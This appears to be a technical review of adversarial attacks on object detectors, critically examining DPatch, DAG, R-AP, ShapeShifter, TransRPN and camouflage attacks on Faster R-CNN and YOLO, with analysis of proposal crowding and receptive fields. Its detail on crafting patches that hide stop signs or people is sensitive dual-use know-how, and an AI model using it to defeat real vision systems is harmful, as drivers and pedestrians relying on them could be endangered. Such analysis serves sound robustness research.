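Liu and colleagues present heat maps of where the detectors' regions fall. These bear on the proposal stage, but they do not show how many real objects still had a well-placed box, whatever its label. That count would have answered the question directly.

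### The choice of target class

The damage to Faster R-CNN depended heavily on the target class. After 200,000 iterations each, the four patches left these scores:

| Target class | mAP left, in per cent |
|---|---|
| cow | 0.38 |
| tv | 0.98 |
| bike | 24.72 |
| boat | 33.50 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the dataset should choose the most effective class. They report that the box loss fell easily for "tv" but not for "bike" or "person". After 100,000 iterations, the class loss for the "bike" patch was close to zero, so the detector labelled the patch as a bike, but it could not locate the patch accurately. They still count this attack as a success because its aim is to disable the detector and the real objects' boxes are wrong too.

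These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that DPatch works mainly by diverting proposals. The RPN's two losses contain no class label, so they are the same whether the false annotation labels the patch a cow or a boat. The label enters only through the detection head's class loss and class-specific box refinement. If a patch hid real objects by making the RPN ignore them, it should do roughly the same damage for every target class, but the "boat" patch left 33 points more than the "cow" patch.

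The same pixels have to lower all four losses at once, so targeting a class that is hard to imitate in a small square could steer the patch away from patterns that would disturb the RPN. Chance may also contribute. Liu and colleagues give one result per target class and don't mention repeating runs with different random starts, so the variation between two "boat" patches is unknown. A few more runs would have shown whether the target class matters as much as it seems to.

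### Size and position

To test the effect of patch size, Liu and colleagues trained three patches targeting "cow" against Faster R-CNN for 200,000 iterations each. The detector's mAP was 0.38 with the 20-pixel patch, 0.36 with the 40-pixel patch, and 0.29 with the 80-pixel patch. They took this as confirmation that larger patches work better.

The order is as expected, but the test could hardly have shown a large effect of patch size. "Cow" was the most effective of the four target classes, so the smallest patch had already removed nearly all the AP, and one with 16 times the area gained only 0.09 points more. Well over half of the remaining AP in each row comes from cows. Without them, the averages are 0.16, 0.14 and 0.10. A size test with "bike" or "boat" would have left larger patches 25 to 33 points to remove.

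Liu and colleagues also infer differences between classes from these numbers. They write that even the 80-pixel patch cannot make the detector thoroughly misclassify bottles, motorbikes, people and plants, and advise attackers to choose the patch size according to the classes they want to attack. With that patch, these four classes have APs of 0.09, 0.43, 0.09 and 0.33, respectively, while cars, which are not on their list, have an AP of 1.00. All of these values are so close to zero that a few detections could change their order.

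The position test is more informative because it used "bike". One patch stayed in the top left corner, and the other was placed at random in each photograph, in training as well. The mAP was 25.14 with the corner patch and 25.51 with the random one. The class values for the corner patch average 25.41, so the printed figure probably has two digits swapped, which would make the true difference 0.10. The paper gives the size of the randomly placed patch as 40 by 40 pixels in the description of the design but 20 by 20 in the results.

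Liu and colleagues conclude from this that an attacker can put DPatch anywhere. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a patch trained for random positions does as much damage on average as one trained for the corner. They did not test the corner patch in other positions or break down the results by position, so a patch in the middle of the picture might work better than one near an edge.

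The results for the two patches are also surprisingly close. No class differs by more than 1.00 point, and seven differ by 0.03 or less. The patches were trained separately and lay in different parts of the photographs, where the randomly placed one would sometimes cover part of an object. Given how much the target class seemed to matter, one would expect two training runs to differ more than this. Liu and colleagues do not comment on the similarity.

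### Transfer and the "black-box" claim

An attacker often cannot obtain the network they want to attack, so it matters whether a patch trained on one detector works on another. Liu and colleagues trained a patch targeting "person" on YOLO and pasted it into the test photographs for Faster R-CNN, which then scored an mAP of 1.72. YOLO scored 0.02 when they tested it with a patch trained on Faster R-CNN. They do not specify the target class or size of that patch.

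An attack is usually weaker against a model it was not trained on. Brown and colleagues, for example, needed a larger sticker to fool a classifier that they had not used in training. DPatch seems to transfer without losing strength. The YOLO-trained patch does about as much damage to Faster R-CNN as the patches trained on it, and the patch trained on Faster R-CNN lowers YOLO's score more than the patches trained on YOLO do, though those scores are too close to zero for the ranking to mean much. It is still odd that a pattern fitted to one network should disable a differently built one so completely. One explanation could be pixel values far outside the valid range, because very large inputs can disturb many convolutional networks whatever their weights.

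An untargeted patch was much less effective when trained with COCO than with Pascal VOC, the dataset used to train the detectors under attack. The COCO patch reduced mAP to 28.00 on Faster R-CNN and 24.34 on YOLO, while the Pascal VOC patch reduced it to 2.90 and, as printed, 0.00. The COCO patch still removed 47 points from Faster R-CNN's mAP. Liu and colleagues do not say which detector they trained the COCO patch on, or whether that detector had itself been trained on COCO, so the drop in effectiveness could come from different photographs, different network weights, or both.

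Because of these tests, the later abstract introduces DPatch as a "black-box" attack, while the earlier one called it an attack based on adversarial patches. Both versions claim that it works without knowledge of the attacked network's architecture and parameters. This is true of the attacked network in the transfer tests, but not of the detector used to train the patch. In the published tests between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, both detectors had also learned the same 20 classes from the same dataset. Liu and colleagues had planned to test transfer between versions of Faster R-CNN with different image networks too, but the paper contains no results for this.

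The DPatch paper goes further and claims that, if only the dataset is known, a patch labelled with any of its classes "can attack any detector". Its own results make "any class" doubtful. The "bike" and "boat" patches left 25 and 33.5 per cent on Faster R-CNN even though they had been trained on that detector, and the paper has no transfer results for either. The claim about "any detector" is based on one pair of architectures. An attacker facing a commercial system would usually not know its training data either. The paper's closest test of this is the COCO patch, which left Faster R-CNN with more than a third of its accuracy.

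## How a small patch could affect distant objects

Liu and colleagues attribute DPatch's effect to where the detector places its regions. In their account, a successful patch attracts nearly all the proposals, so the detection head works only on that corner of the image, and the car and the pedestrian go undetected because no proposal covers them. This does not explain how a square patch 40 pixels wide could affect a car several hundred pixels away. The patch might take the car's place in the list of proposals, lower the objectness of boxes on the car, or change the features the head uses to recognize the car.

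### Where the regions fall

To check their explanation, Liu and colleagues pasted a patch into the top left corner of every test photograph, added up the regions each detector produced, and mapped how often they fell in each part of the image. On the map for Faster R-CNN, darker colours mark more frequent areas. Without the patch, the proposals are spread fairly evenly. With it, they concentrate on the left side. The map for YOLO gives a number for each grid cell. The patch draws the boxes into cells 1 and 2, while without it they are spread over the whole grid. (The "RoIs" on the YOLO map are presumably the boxes it predicts with some confidence.)

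The maps are good evidence that the regions moved, but a frequency map can look heavily concentrated in one place even when most proposals lie outside it. Suppose Faster R-CNN normally spreads its 300 proposals evenly over 100 parts of the image, three in each. If 100 of them moved to the corner and the other 200 thinned out to about two in each part, the corner would be about 50 times as dark as any other part, even though two thirds of the proposals would still lie outside it.

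The maps also don't isolate the cause, because a patch that disturbs the shared feature map can move the proposals and spoil the classification at the same time. No experiment in the DPatch paper attacks the RPN alone. Ren and colleagues had kept a detection head fixed and changed only the source of its proposals, a method that could separate the two effects. For DPatch, this would mean running the head on the patched photograph with the proposals from the clean one. If the car reappeared, misplaced proposals had hidden it, but if it stayed missing, the changed features were enough to hide it.

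### Crowding out the real objects

Faster R-CNN passes only 300 proposals to its second stage, so a patch could in principle hide a car by filling the list. YOLO also lost nearly all its accuracy, but this mechanism cannot explain that loss, because YOLO's grid cells do not compete for a limited number of places. A confident box in the top left cell does not affect the car's box in another cell, since NMS only removes boxes that overlap.

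In Faster R-CNN, NMS makes the list hard to fill from one place. Two boxes 128 pixels square, one shifted sideways by $d$ pixels, have

$$IoU = \frac{128 - d}{128 + d}.$$

The IoU drops to the NMS threshold of 0.7 at $d = 22.6$, so both boxes survive only if they are more than about 23 pixels apart. For boxes 64 pixels square, the size of the default patch after enlargement, the minimum separation is about 11 pixels. If the RPN has learned to fit its boxes tightly to the patch, the boxes are near copies of each other, so NMS deletes most of them and the patch takes up fewer places in the proposal list.

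Crowding would work best if the RPN kept its boxes at the anchor sizes and gave high objectness to every box that touches the patch. To touch the patch, a box that is 128 pixels square and lies inside the image must have its left and top edges within the first 64 pixels. If the boxes are spaced 23 pixels apart, three fit in each direction, or nine in total. A staggered arrangement fits about 18.

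In an image of 800 by 600 pixels, about 1,860 of the roughly 17,000 anchors touch the patch. This count covers all nine kinds of anchor and includes those that extend past the edge of the image, which the detector uses at test time and cuts off at the border. In Ren and colleagues' figures, NMS reduces about 20,000 boxes to 2,000. If it thins the boxes around the patch at a similar rate, fewer than 200 remain. The true number is probably lower, because cutting boxes off at the corner makes them more alike. Around two thirds of the anchors that touch the patch are of the largest size, and the patch fills at most 1.6 per cent of a full box of 512 by 512 pixels. DPatch is not trained to raise the RPN's scores for such boxes, since the false annotation marks them as background.

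Even on these generous assumptions, more than 100 proposals are left for the rest of the image. Ren and colleagues lost less than two points of mAP when they cut the list from 300 proposals to 100, so crowding out by a corner patch should lower mAP by only a few points, provided the real objects keep their rank among the remaining boxes. For mAP to fall by 70 points, the patch must also change what the detector computes for the objects themselves.

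### How far the patch reaches

The RPN computes an anchor's objectness from its receptive field, so a patch outside that field cannot change the score. With VGG-16, the field is 228 pixels across and extends 114 pixels in each direction from its centre. A 64 by 64 pixel patch in the top-left corner therefore affects only anchors centred within 178 pixels of both the left and top edges, an area that covers about 7 per cent of an 800 by 600 image.

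Deeper networks have larger fields. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the size of the field as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves at each step. The product is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions in the input to layer $l$. A window three positions wide thus adds only 2 pixels in the first layer but 32 pixels late in the network, where neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart.

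ResNet-101 has five groups of layers. In Faster R-CNN, both the RPN and the detection head use the output of the fourth, according to 1Cademy's *ResNet Adaptation in Faster R-CNN*. That group contains 23 windows of width three, which alone add 736 pixels. With the earlier layers and the RPN's own window, the total is

$$1 + 6 + 4 + 24 + 64 + 736 + 32 = 867.$$

The same corner patch can now affect anchors up to about 498 pixels from both edges, or 52 per cent of the image.

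The patch's reach is evidence about which network Liu and colleagues attacked, which is uncertain. With VGG-16, the patch could change the RPN's output at about 121 of some 1,850 positions on the feature map. Everywhere else, the objectness scores and box corrections would be unchanged. A car in the lower right would keep its boxes, its scores and the features that the head uses to classify it. The patch could remove the car only by crowding it out of the proposals, which would require the roughly 1,100 anchors within reach to produce about 300 distinct boxes that all outrank the car's. The mAP of 0 that the earlier version of the DPatch paper reports for VGG-16 is therefore very hard to explain. The attacked rows in the tables more likely come from ResNet-101, unless an error in the evaluation lowered the scores.

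Even for ResNet-101, 52 per cent overstates the reach, because pixels near the edge of the receptive field have very little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence as the derivative of the network's output with respect to that pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. Pixels at the edge have less influence because they can affect the output along far fewer paths through the layers than central pixels can. In a simplified network, they proved that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective receptive field, the part with noticeable influence, grows only with the square root of that number.

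(The term is a source of confusion. Ren and colleagues call the 228 pixels of VGG-16 an "effective receptive field", and Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, define it as the area that can possibly influence a neuron. Both mean what Luo and colleagues call the theoretical field.)

Luo and colleagues also measured a residual network trained to label street scenes, with 16 pixels between positions as in Faster R-CNN. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels across, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels to about 150 during training. If ResNet-101 has the same ratio of effective to theoretical field inside Faster R-CNN, its effective field is around 260 pixels across, and the corner patch noticeably influences about 8 per cent of the image. This is a rough guess from one network trained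 for another task, but it is close to the theoretical figure for VGG-16.

A limited reach also implies that the patch's position should matter. Averaged over all positions, a 64-pixel patch falls within the theoretical receptive field of 15 per cent of the image with VGG-16 and 82 per cent with ResNet-101, compared with 7 and 52 per cent from the corner. A patch in the centre also touches nearly three times as many anchors as one in the corner, which would make crowding much easier. A randomly placed patch should therefore do clearly more damage than one in the corner. In Liu and colleagues' test with "bike" patches, however, mAP differed by less than half a point between the two placements, which neither the crowding nor the lower-objectness explanation predicts.

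### Invisible noise in the background

A different attack provides the best evidence that an object's surroundings affect its proposals. In *Attacking Object Detectors via Imperceptible Patches on Background*, Li, Bian and Lyu (2019) added faint noise to a few small areas of the background and left the objects unchanged. Their loss uses only the RPN's outputs and has three parts. The first lowers the objectness of boxes that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.5, the second pushes the corrections to those boxes away from the right values, and the third raises the objectness of boxes around the noisy areas.

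The attack computes new noise for every photograph. It first groups nearby objects and gives each group three noisy areas, each initially a fifth of the object's size. It places them where the gradient of the loss is strongest, but at least a fifth of the object's diagonal away from the object. For up to 250 iterations, it changes the pixels and lets the areas grow, stopping early if the noise becomes too strong or no correct proposals remain. After each step, it clips the pixels to the range 0 to 255.

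A second version, *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2019), reports identical results for Faster R-CNN but a different limit on the noise. The two limits correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 4.5 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Because the results are identical, they probably come from a single set of runs, and it is unclear which limit applied.

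Li and colleagues tested five versions of Faster R-CNN on 2,000 photographs from COCO. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 and the theoretical receptive field that Araujo and colleagues calculated for the last layer of each image network. The RPN usually works from an earlier layer, where the receptive fields are smaller but rank in the same order.

| Image network | Field in pixels | No attack | Random noise | Lower objectness on objects | Higher objectness near the noise | All three losses |
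|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 212 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| MobileNet | 315 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 31.6 | 36.0 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 52.2 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 1027 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 39.9 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 1507 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 36.8 |

Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the damage depends on the noise's pattern. Li and colleagues also computed noise for the whole image and then kept only the part that lay far enough from the objects. This lowered the score by at most 4.4 points, which suggests that noise in the background has to be optimized for that region to do much damage.

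Lowering objectness does more damage in networks with larger receptive fields, from 11.7 points with VGG-16 to 31.7 with ResNet-152. Raising objectness near the noise, which does not depend on reaching the object, does 10 to 14 points of damage on all five networks, so the increase is probably not because deeper networks are easier to attack in general. This pattern is consistent with a larger receptive field letting more of the background influence an object's score. However, the comparison covers only five networks, and they differ in much more than their receptive fields.

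The higher objectness near the noise is also the closest thing to a test of crowding. These false proposals displace others, but they can also become false detections, which lower mAP even if the detector still finds every real object. The mAP loss of 10 to 14 points includes both effects, so crowding accounts for only part of it. Even the full loss is far below what Liu and colleagues reported.

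Two further results fit the receptive-field argument. The attack weakened on all five detectors as Li and colleagues moved the noise further from the objects, and it did the most harm to small objects. They sorted the objects into four groups by size. For the smallest group, about a quarter of the objects, mAP on the VGG-16 version fell from 19.5 to 4.4, while for the largest it fell only from 64.1 to 60.7. Li and colleagues suggest that the background fills more of the receptive field when the object is small. With ResNet-152, whose receptive field is much larger, mAP fell from 72.0 to 43.2 even for the largest objects.

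These experiments show that valid and nearly invisible pixel changes can have a contextual effect, meaning an effect on detections of objects that the patch does not touch. They are weaker evidence about DPatch, which uses one pattern for all photographs and places it without regard to the objects. Li and colleagues fitted their noise to each photograph and could place it close to its target, as little as 20 pixels away for an object with a diagonal of 100 pixels. Their results also do not completely separate the two stages, because the loss involves only the RPN but the noise also alters the features that the detection head receives.

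The noise transferred poorly, too. When Li and colleagues applied noise computed for one version of Faster R-CNN to another, mAP fell by at most 6.5 points. It fell by at most about two points when they transferred noise between Faster R-CNN and two versions of YOLO, in either direction. A DPatch patch trained on either Faster R-CNN or YOLO brought the other detector's mAP close to zero. Faint noise fitted to one photograph and one network should transfer less well than a bright patch trained on thousands of photographs, but the gap is so large that a shared sensitivity to context does not seem enough to explain DPatch's transfer.

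### Changed features in the detection head

The detector can still miss a car that has a well-placed proposal if the detection head classifies that proposal as background. The head uses features from inside the proposal, but each feature depends on a much larger part of the image. With ResNet-101, the theoretical receptive field of one feature is 835 pixels across, slightly less than for the RPN. The fifth group of layers runs on each proposal separately, as 1Cademy describes, so it mixes features within the proposal and does not extend the patch's reach.

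VGG-16's features have a receptive field of 196 pixels, so a 64-pixel patch in a corner affects only features centred within 162 pixels of both edges that meet there. A large object near the corner may have both changed and unchanged features. If the patch changes one column of seven cells in the head's 7 by 7 grid, the other 42 cells still describe the object and, with ordinary feature values, should often be enough to recognize it.

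This route would explain why the target class mattered so much in Liu and colleagues' tests, since the class label enters the training only through the head. It would also fit their remark that Faster R-CNN labels all detected objects as the target class. The near-zero AP for real televisions under the "tv" patch does not rule it out, because the head can relabel an object as background as easily as it can relabel it as a television, or it can spoil the final box correction. The distance limit still applies to this route. The head's features have slightly smaller receptive fields than the RPN's scores, so a patch too far from a car to affect the RPN's scores for it is also too far away to affect the head's features for it.

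### What extreme pixel values could add

Pixel values far outside the valid range could make it easier for a patch to disturb both the objectness scores and the head's features. The measurements above did not test this, so what follows is reasoning from how the networks work.

A distant pixel has little influence because the layers pass on only a tiny fraction of its value, and a larger value can partly make up for that. The Gaussian shape that Luo and colleagues found allows a rough estimate of how much. They count a pixel as part of the effective field if its influence exceeds about 4.5 per cent of the central pixel's, which puts the edge of the field about 75 pixels from the centre in their street-scene network. With a value 30 times as large, a pixel could have the same effect from about 109 pixels away as an ordinary pixel at the edge. With a value 1,000 times as large, the distance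 would be about 135 pixels, so on this estimate the patch's reach grows much more slowly than its values.

The estimate may well be too low. A Gaussian fits the middle of the field better than its far edge, where the true influence could be many times greater. The default patch also has more than 12,000 colour values after enlargement, and training can make them all shift the output in the same direction. Most importantly, a derivative describes the effect of a small change to an ordinary image. Many units in these networks output zero until their input passes a threshold, so a very bright patch can switch on units that no normal photograph would activate at that place, and switch off others. The influence measured on normal photographs then no longer applies.

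Large values would matter in the detection head even if they reached only part of a proposal. Taking the maximum in each cell keeps an unusually large value and discards the ordinary ones next to it. If a feature in one cell is 50 times its normal size, it can outweigh the same feature in the other 48 cells combined. An object with only a corner inside the patch's reach could then lose its correct label, even if most of its features were intact and the proposals stayed in the same places.

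If every layer works locally, the patch cannot affect anything beyond the theoretical receptive field, however large the values are. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales features by their mean and variance, can break this condition. During training, as Araujo and colleagues note, a network computes the mean and variance from all positions, so every feature depends on the whole image. At test time it normally uses fixed values, and according to 1Cademy's description, Faster R-CNN with ResNet uses means and variances computed beforehand. But if the detector ran with this step still in training mode, a patch with extreme values would shift the mean and variance for the entire image and could disrupt the detection of a car at any distance. The DPatch paper does not mention how its detectors handled this step.

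## Attacking proposals compared with attacking classification

Before designing DPatch, Liu and colleagues had found that Brown and colleagues' toaster patch, made for image classifiers, did not disturb Faster R-CNN. They showed this with one photograph and no mAP over a test set, and the patch had disadvantages unrelated to proposals. Brown and colleagues had trained it on classifiers with different weights. The detectors in the DPatch paper were also trained on Pascal VOC, which has no "toaster" class, so if one of them processed the photograph, it could not have reported a toaster. Still, Brown and colleagues had predicted this result, and the way a detector produces its output gives good reason to expect it.

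### One answer or many

A classifier turns its raw scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A patch can fool a classifier just by being more conspicuous than the real object. Suppose the raw score for "banana" is 10, the score for "toaster" is 4, and all other classes are negligible. The classifier then gives "banana" a probability of 99.8 per cent. If a patch raises the toaster's score to 14, that probability falls to 1.8 per cent, although the banana's score has not changed.

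Faster R-CNN computes a separate set of class probabilities for each proposal. It can assign 99 per cent to "toaster" for the proposal on the patch and 99 per cent to "banana" for the proposal on the banana, and output both detections. To hide the banana, a patch has to change the scores of the banana's proposals.

Liu and colleagues instead pointed to the number of targets. They wrote that Faster R-CNN generates about 20,000 regions for classification, far more than the toaster patch can attack. That is the number of anchors, and the detection head classifies only 300 proposals. Still, counting targets was a common explanation. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, counts the whole image as a classifier's only target. For a detector, it counts roughly the square of the number of pixels, since any two pixels can be opposite corners of a box. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels contains nearly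 nine billion boxes. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) also attributes the failure of classifier patches to the many regions that a detector proposes.

The number of boxes exaggerates the difficulty of the attack, because neighbouring boxes share most of their features and a change that fools one will often fool the next. The separate probabilities for each box, rather than the number of boxes, explain why a patch that dominates a classifier's output can leave the detection of a single nearby banana unchanged.

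### What an attack on proposals has to do differently

The RPN does not predict classes. An attack on it can lower a car's objectness score or misplace its box, but it cannot change the car's label to "boat". But the attacker doesn't need to know what the objects are, and the same loss works for all 80 COCO classes.

Losing a proposal is also more final than losing a label, since the head cannot recover an object that no proposal covers. An attack on the head has to mislabel every proposal on a car, because one box still labelled "car" is enough for a correct detection. If 30 proposals cover the car and the attack has a 90 per cent chance of mislabelling each one, independently of the others, it mislabels all 30 only 4 per cent of the time. Real proposals overlap too much to be independent, so the true figure would be higher. An attack on the RPN faces much the same problem one stage earlier,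 since it has to keep every usable box on the car out of the 300 passed to the head.

Between the two stages, the detector ranks the boxes, applies NMS and keeps 300 of them, and none of these steps is smooth. If the car's best box ranks 280th, a slight drop in its objectness leaves the list unchanged, but a little more removes the box. The list therefore changes only in jumps and has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent on the head's loss gets no signal that pushing the car off the list would help.

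*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018), an attack on the head, treats the list of proposals as fixed within each step. It runs the RPN, changes the pixels to fool the head on the proposals that survive, and then runs the RPN again. Chen and colleagues found the method good enough in practice. The gradient still reaches the image through the features inside each proposal. An attacker who wants to influence the selection itself has to add a loss on the RPN's scores before the ranking. DPatch does this automatically because it uses the detector's complete training loss.

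A targeted attack depends on both stages. For a detector to report a stop sign as a person, the RPN must still propose the sign and the head must label it a person. Suppressing the proposal makes the detector miss the sign, which may suit an untargeted attacker even better but makes a targeted attack fail. DPatch requires even more, because the RPN has to propose the patch and reject everything else.

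### Changing the class of every proposal

The attacks that follow date from 2017 to 2021, and their results describe the detectors of that period. In the earliest of them, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, added faint noise to the whole image and aimed it at the head's classification. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), minimizes

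$$L = \sum_{n}\big[f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the image, $t_n$ is a proposal, and $f_c$ is the head's raw score for class $c$. The label $l_n$ is the true class, and $l'_n$ is a wrong class chosen at random. The sum covers proposals that overlap a real object and that the head classifies correctly with some confidence. At each step, only the proposals that the head still classifies correctly contribute.

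The first difficulty in attacking classification was that the noise also changed the proposals. When Xie and colleagues fitted noise to the RPN's usual 300 proposals, the RPN proposed different boxes, which the head could classify correctly. They therefore raised the NMS threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the noise, which left about 3,000 proposals per image. At the higher threshold, two boxes 128 pixels square need to be only 7 pixels apart for both to survive, rather than 23. Any new box the RPN proposed was then close to one on which the attack had already fooled the head. The mAP fell as they included more proposals.

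On Pascal VOC 2007, DAG lowered the mAP of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 69.1 to 5.9, typically changing pixel values by less than one step on the 0–255 scale. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the noise, mAP was 68.7, so the drop came from the noise's pattern rather than its strength. An attacker can therefore disable Faster R-CNN almost completely without using a loss term for the RPN. But the noise may also have disturbed the proposals, because both stages share the feature map.

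ShapeShifter also attacks the head's classification, but it changes only the object, a printed stop sign. With $m$ proposals $r_i$, its loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell_{class}(r_i, y') + c\,\lVert x' - x_o \rVert^2,$$

averaged over many backgrounds, sizes and rotations. The first term rewards the target class $y'$ on every proposal. The second keeps the altered sign $x'$ close to the real sign $x_o$, and a smaller $c$ gives a stronger but more conspicuous pattern. Chen and colleagues allowed changes only in the red area, so that people could still read the white letters. They also passed the pixel values through a function that keeps them in the valid range.

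They photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Faster R-CNN, using the Inception-v2 image network, labelled the conspicuous "person" sign a person in 13 of the 15 photographs and a stop sign in one. It labelled the "sports ball" sign a sports ball in only six, but again called it a stop sign only once. A fainter version of the "person" sign worked in two photographs.

Chen and colleagues then drove towards the signs with a camera running. In 405 frames of the "person" sign, the detector reported a person 190 times, a stop sign once, and nothing 214 times. The targeted attack thus succeeded in fewer than half the frames, but the detector failed to recognize the stop sign in all but one. For the frames without a detection, Chen and colleagues' results don't show whether the RPN stopped proposing the sign or the head spread its confidence so widely that no class reached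 the 30 per cent they required.

The ShapeShifter drive-by tests also included an ordinary stop sign beside the printed one, and Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in every frame of all three drives. The printed pattern could hide its own sign but had no noticeable effect on the one next to it. ShapeShifter's loss did not optimize for such an effect, but the result still contrasts strikingly with what Liu and colleagues reported for a patch in the corner of the image.

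### Changing the RPN's output

The group behind the background noise of the previous section had earlier attacked the RPN with noise over the whole image. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, called the method R-AP. Its loss is

$$L = \sum_j z_j\big[\log s_j + \lVert \Delta_j - \tau \rVert^2\big],$$

where $s_j$ is the objectness of proposal $j$ and $\Delta_j$ holds the four corrections to its box. The switch $z_j$ is 1 if the proposal has an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and an objectness above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Minimizing the first term lowers objectness. The second pulls the corrections towards $\tau$, which has the absurdly large value of 100,000 in each component, so that the boxes end up in the wrong place with the wrong shape. The attacker needs the positions of the real objects but not their classes.

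On 3,000 COCO photographs, R-AP lowered the mAP of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN at an IoU of 0.5 from 59.2 to 5.1, while random noise lowered it only to 58.7. Deeper networks lost somewhat less accuracy, with the ResNet-152 version falling from 64.8 to 17.3. R-AP reduced the accuracy of the VGG-16 detector about as much as DAG did, but the two attacks used different datasets and amounts of noise, so their scores don't show which stage is easier to attack.

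As written, R-AP's formula attacks the boxes far more than the objectness. The slope of the second term with respect to a single correction is about 200,000. The slope of the first with respect to a proposal's raw objectness score is $1 - s_j$, which is below 0.6 for any proposal that the switch lets through. Both terms have equal weight and the attack rescales only their combined gradient, so the objectness term barely affects the direction of each step. Unless the code weights the terms differently, R-AP would still attack the proposal stage, but mostly by pushing proposals off their objects, with any loss of objectness as a side effect.

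In a later paper, the group dropped the RPN's outputs from the loss altogether. Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, compared the feature maps of the clean image, $f_i$, with those of the attacked image, $f'_i$, and minimized their average similarity over three layers:

$$L = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{f_i \cdot f'_i}{\lVert f_i \rVert\,\lVert f'_i \rVert}.$$

Each term is 1 if the two maps are proportional and falls as they diverge. The noise again covers the whole image and changes each pixel value by at most 15 on the 0–255 scale. On 1,000 COCO photographs, it reduced the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN's mAP from 47 to 0 within 20 iterations.

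Despite its name, TransRPN is hardly an attack on proposals. In VGG-16, the three layers it targets are in the image network that produces the feature map shared by the RPN and the detection head. Its loss does not include boxes, objectness scores or classes, and both stages receive the damaged features.

### Attacking both stages

DPatch attacks both stages because it trains a separate patch on all four of the detector's losses. The damage it did to Faster R-CNN depended heavily on the target class.

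Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, also attacked both stages but put their patterns on the object itself. They optimized patterns for up to eight regions of a person's clothing and accessories so that one set would work on any wearer. Their loss has the form

$$L = L_{RPN} + \lambda_1 L_{class} + \lambda_2 L_{box} + L_{smooth}.$$

The first term pushes objectness towards "background" and distorts the proposals. The next two make the head mislabel the person, for example as a dog, and misplace the final box. The last discourages noisy patterns. For the first 100 iterations, the attack uses only the RPN and smoothness terms, and it adds the head terms once good proposals have become scarce. This order makes sense for hiding people, but it works against a targeted attack, because the head can't label a proposal "dog" after that proposal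 has disappeared.

Huang and colleagues also ran the attack with the class loss alone, which makes theirs the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They rendered people in virtual scenes and counted how often a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN detected a person with at least 50 per cent confidence, wherever it put the box. Without the patterns, it detected a person in 95 to 98 per cent of the images.

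| Losses | Simulated stretching of the cloth | Standing | Walking | Sitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPN, class and box | yes | 7 | 4 | 46 |
| Class only | yes | 18 | 6 | 54 |
| RPN, class and box | no | 66 | 33 | 76 |
| Class only, as in ShapeShifter | no | 70 | 39 | 78 |

The joint attack did better in every pose, and the gap for standing people was wider on a ResNet-101 version, with 11 per cent still recognized compared with 30 per cent. But simulating how cloth stretches during the optimization made far more difference than adding the other losses. Huang and colleagues credit the gain to attacking the RPN and the head jointly, but the comparison adds two losses at once. No run left out only $L_{RPN}$, so some or all of the gain could come from the head's box loss.

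The patterns also worked on real people. In six video clips of volunteers walking towards the camera, the detector recognized a person in 15 to 34 per cent of the frames. As with ShapeShifter, the pattern lay on the object it was meant to hide, so these results are little evidence of whether a patch in a far corner of the image would work.

### Whether the RPN is a shared weak point

In the R-AP paper, Li and colleagues argued that most detectors of the time relied on a few standard RPNs. Noise that disabled these RPNs should therefore disable many detectors, even if the attacker knew nothing about the rest of the system.

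Their own transfer results only modestly support this. The noise that reduced the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN to 5.1 left the ResNet-101 version with 52.7 of its 63.5 points, although both use the same RPN design. R-FCN, a two-stage detector with a different second stage, kept 54.5 of its 60.1 points. Adding noise from five RPNs, each at half strength, reduced R-FCN to 47.0, still more than three quarters of its original score.

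TransRPN transferred much better, and the paper calls the RPN a "common bottleneck" of detectors. It also tests the older losses under the same noise limit, so readers can see where the improvement came from. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for noise computed on the VGG-16 RPN. SSD, like YOLO, is a one-stage detector.

| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | SSD, VGG-16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
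|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47 | 62 | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| Objectness | 2 | 42 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| Box corrections | 2 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 27 |
| Features | 0 | 3 | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| Features and objectness | 0 | 10 | 14 | 27 | 15 |

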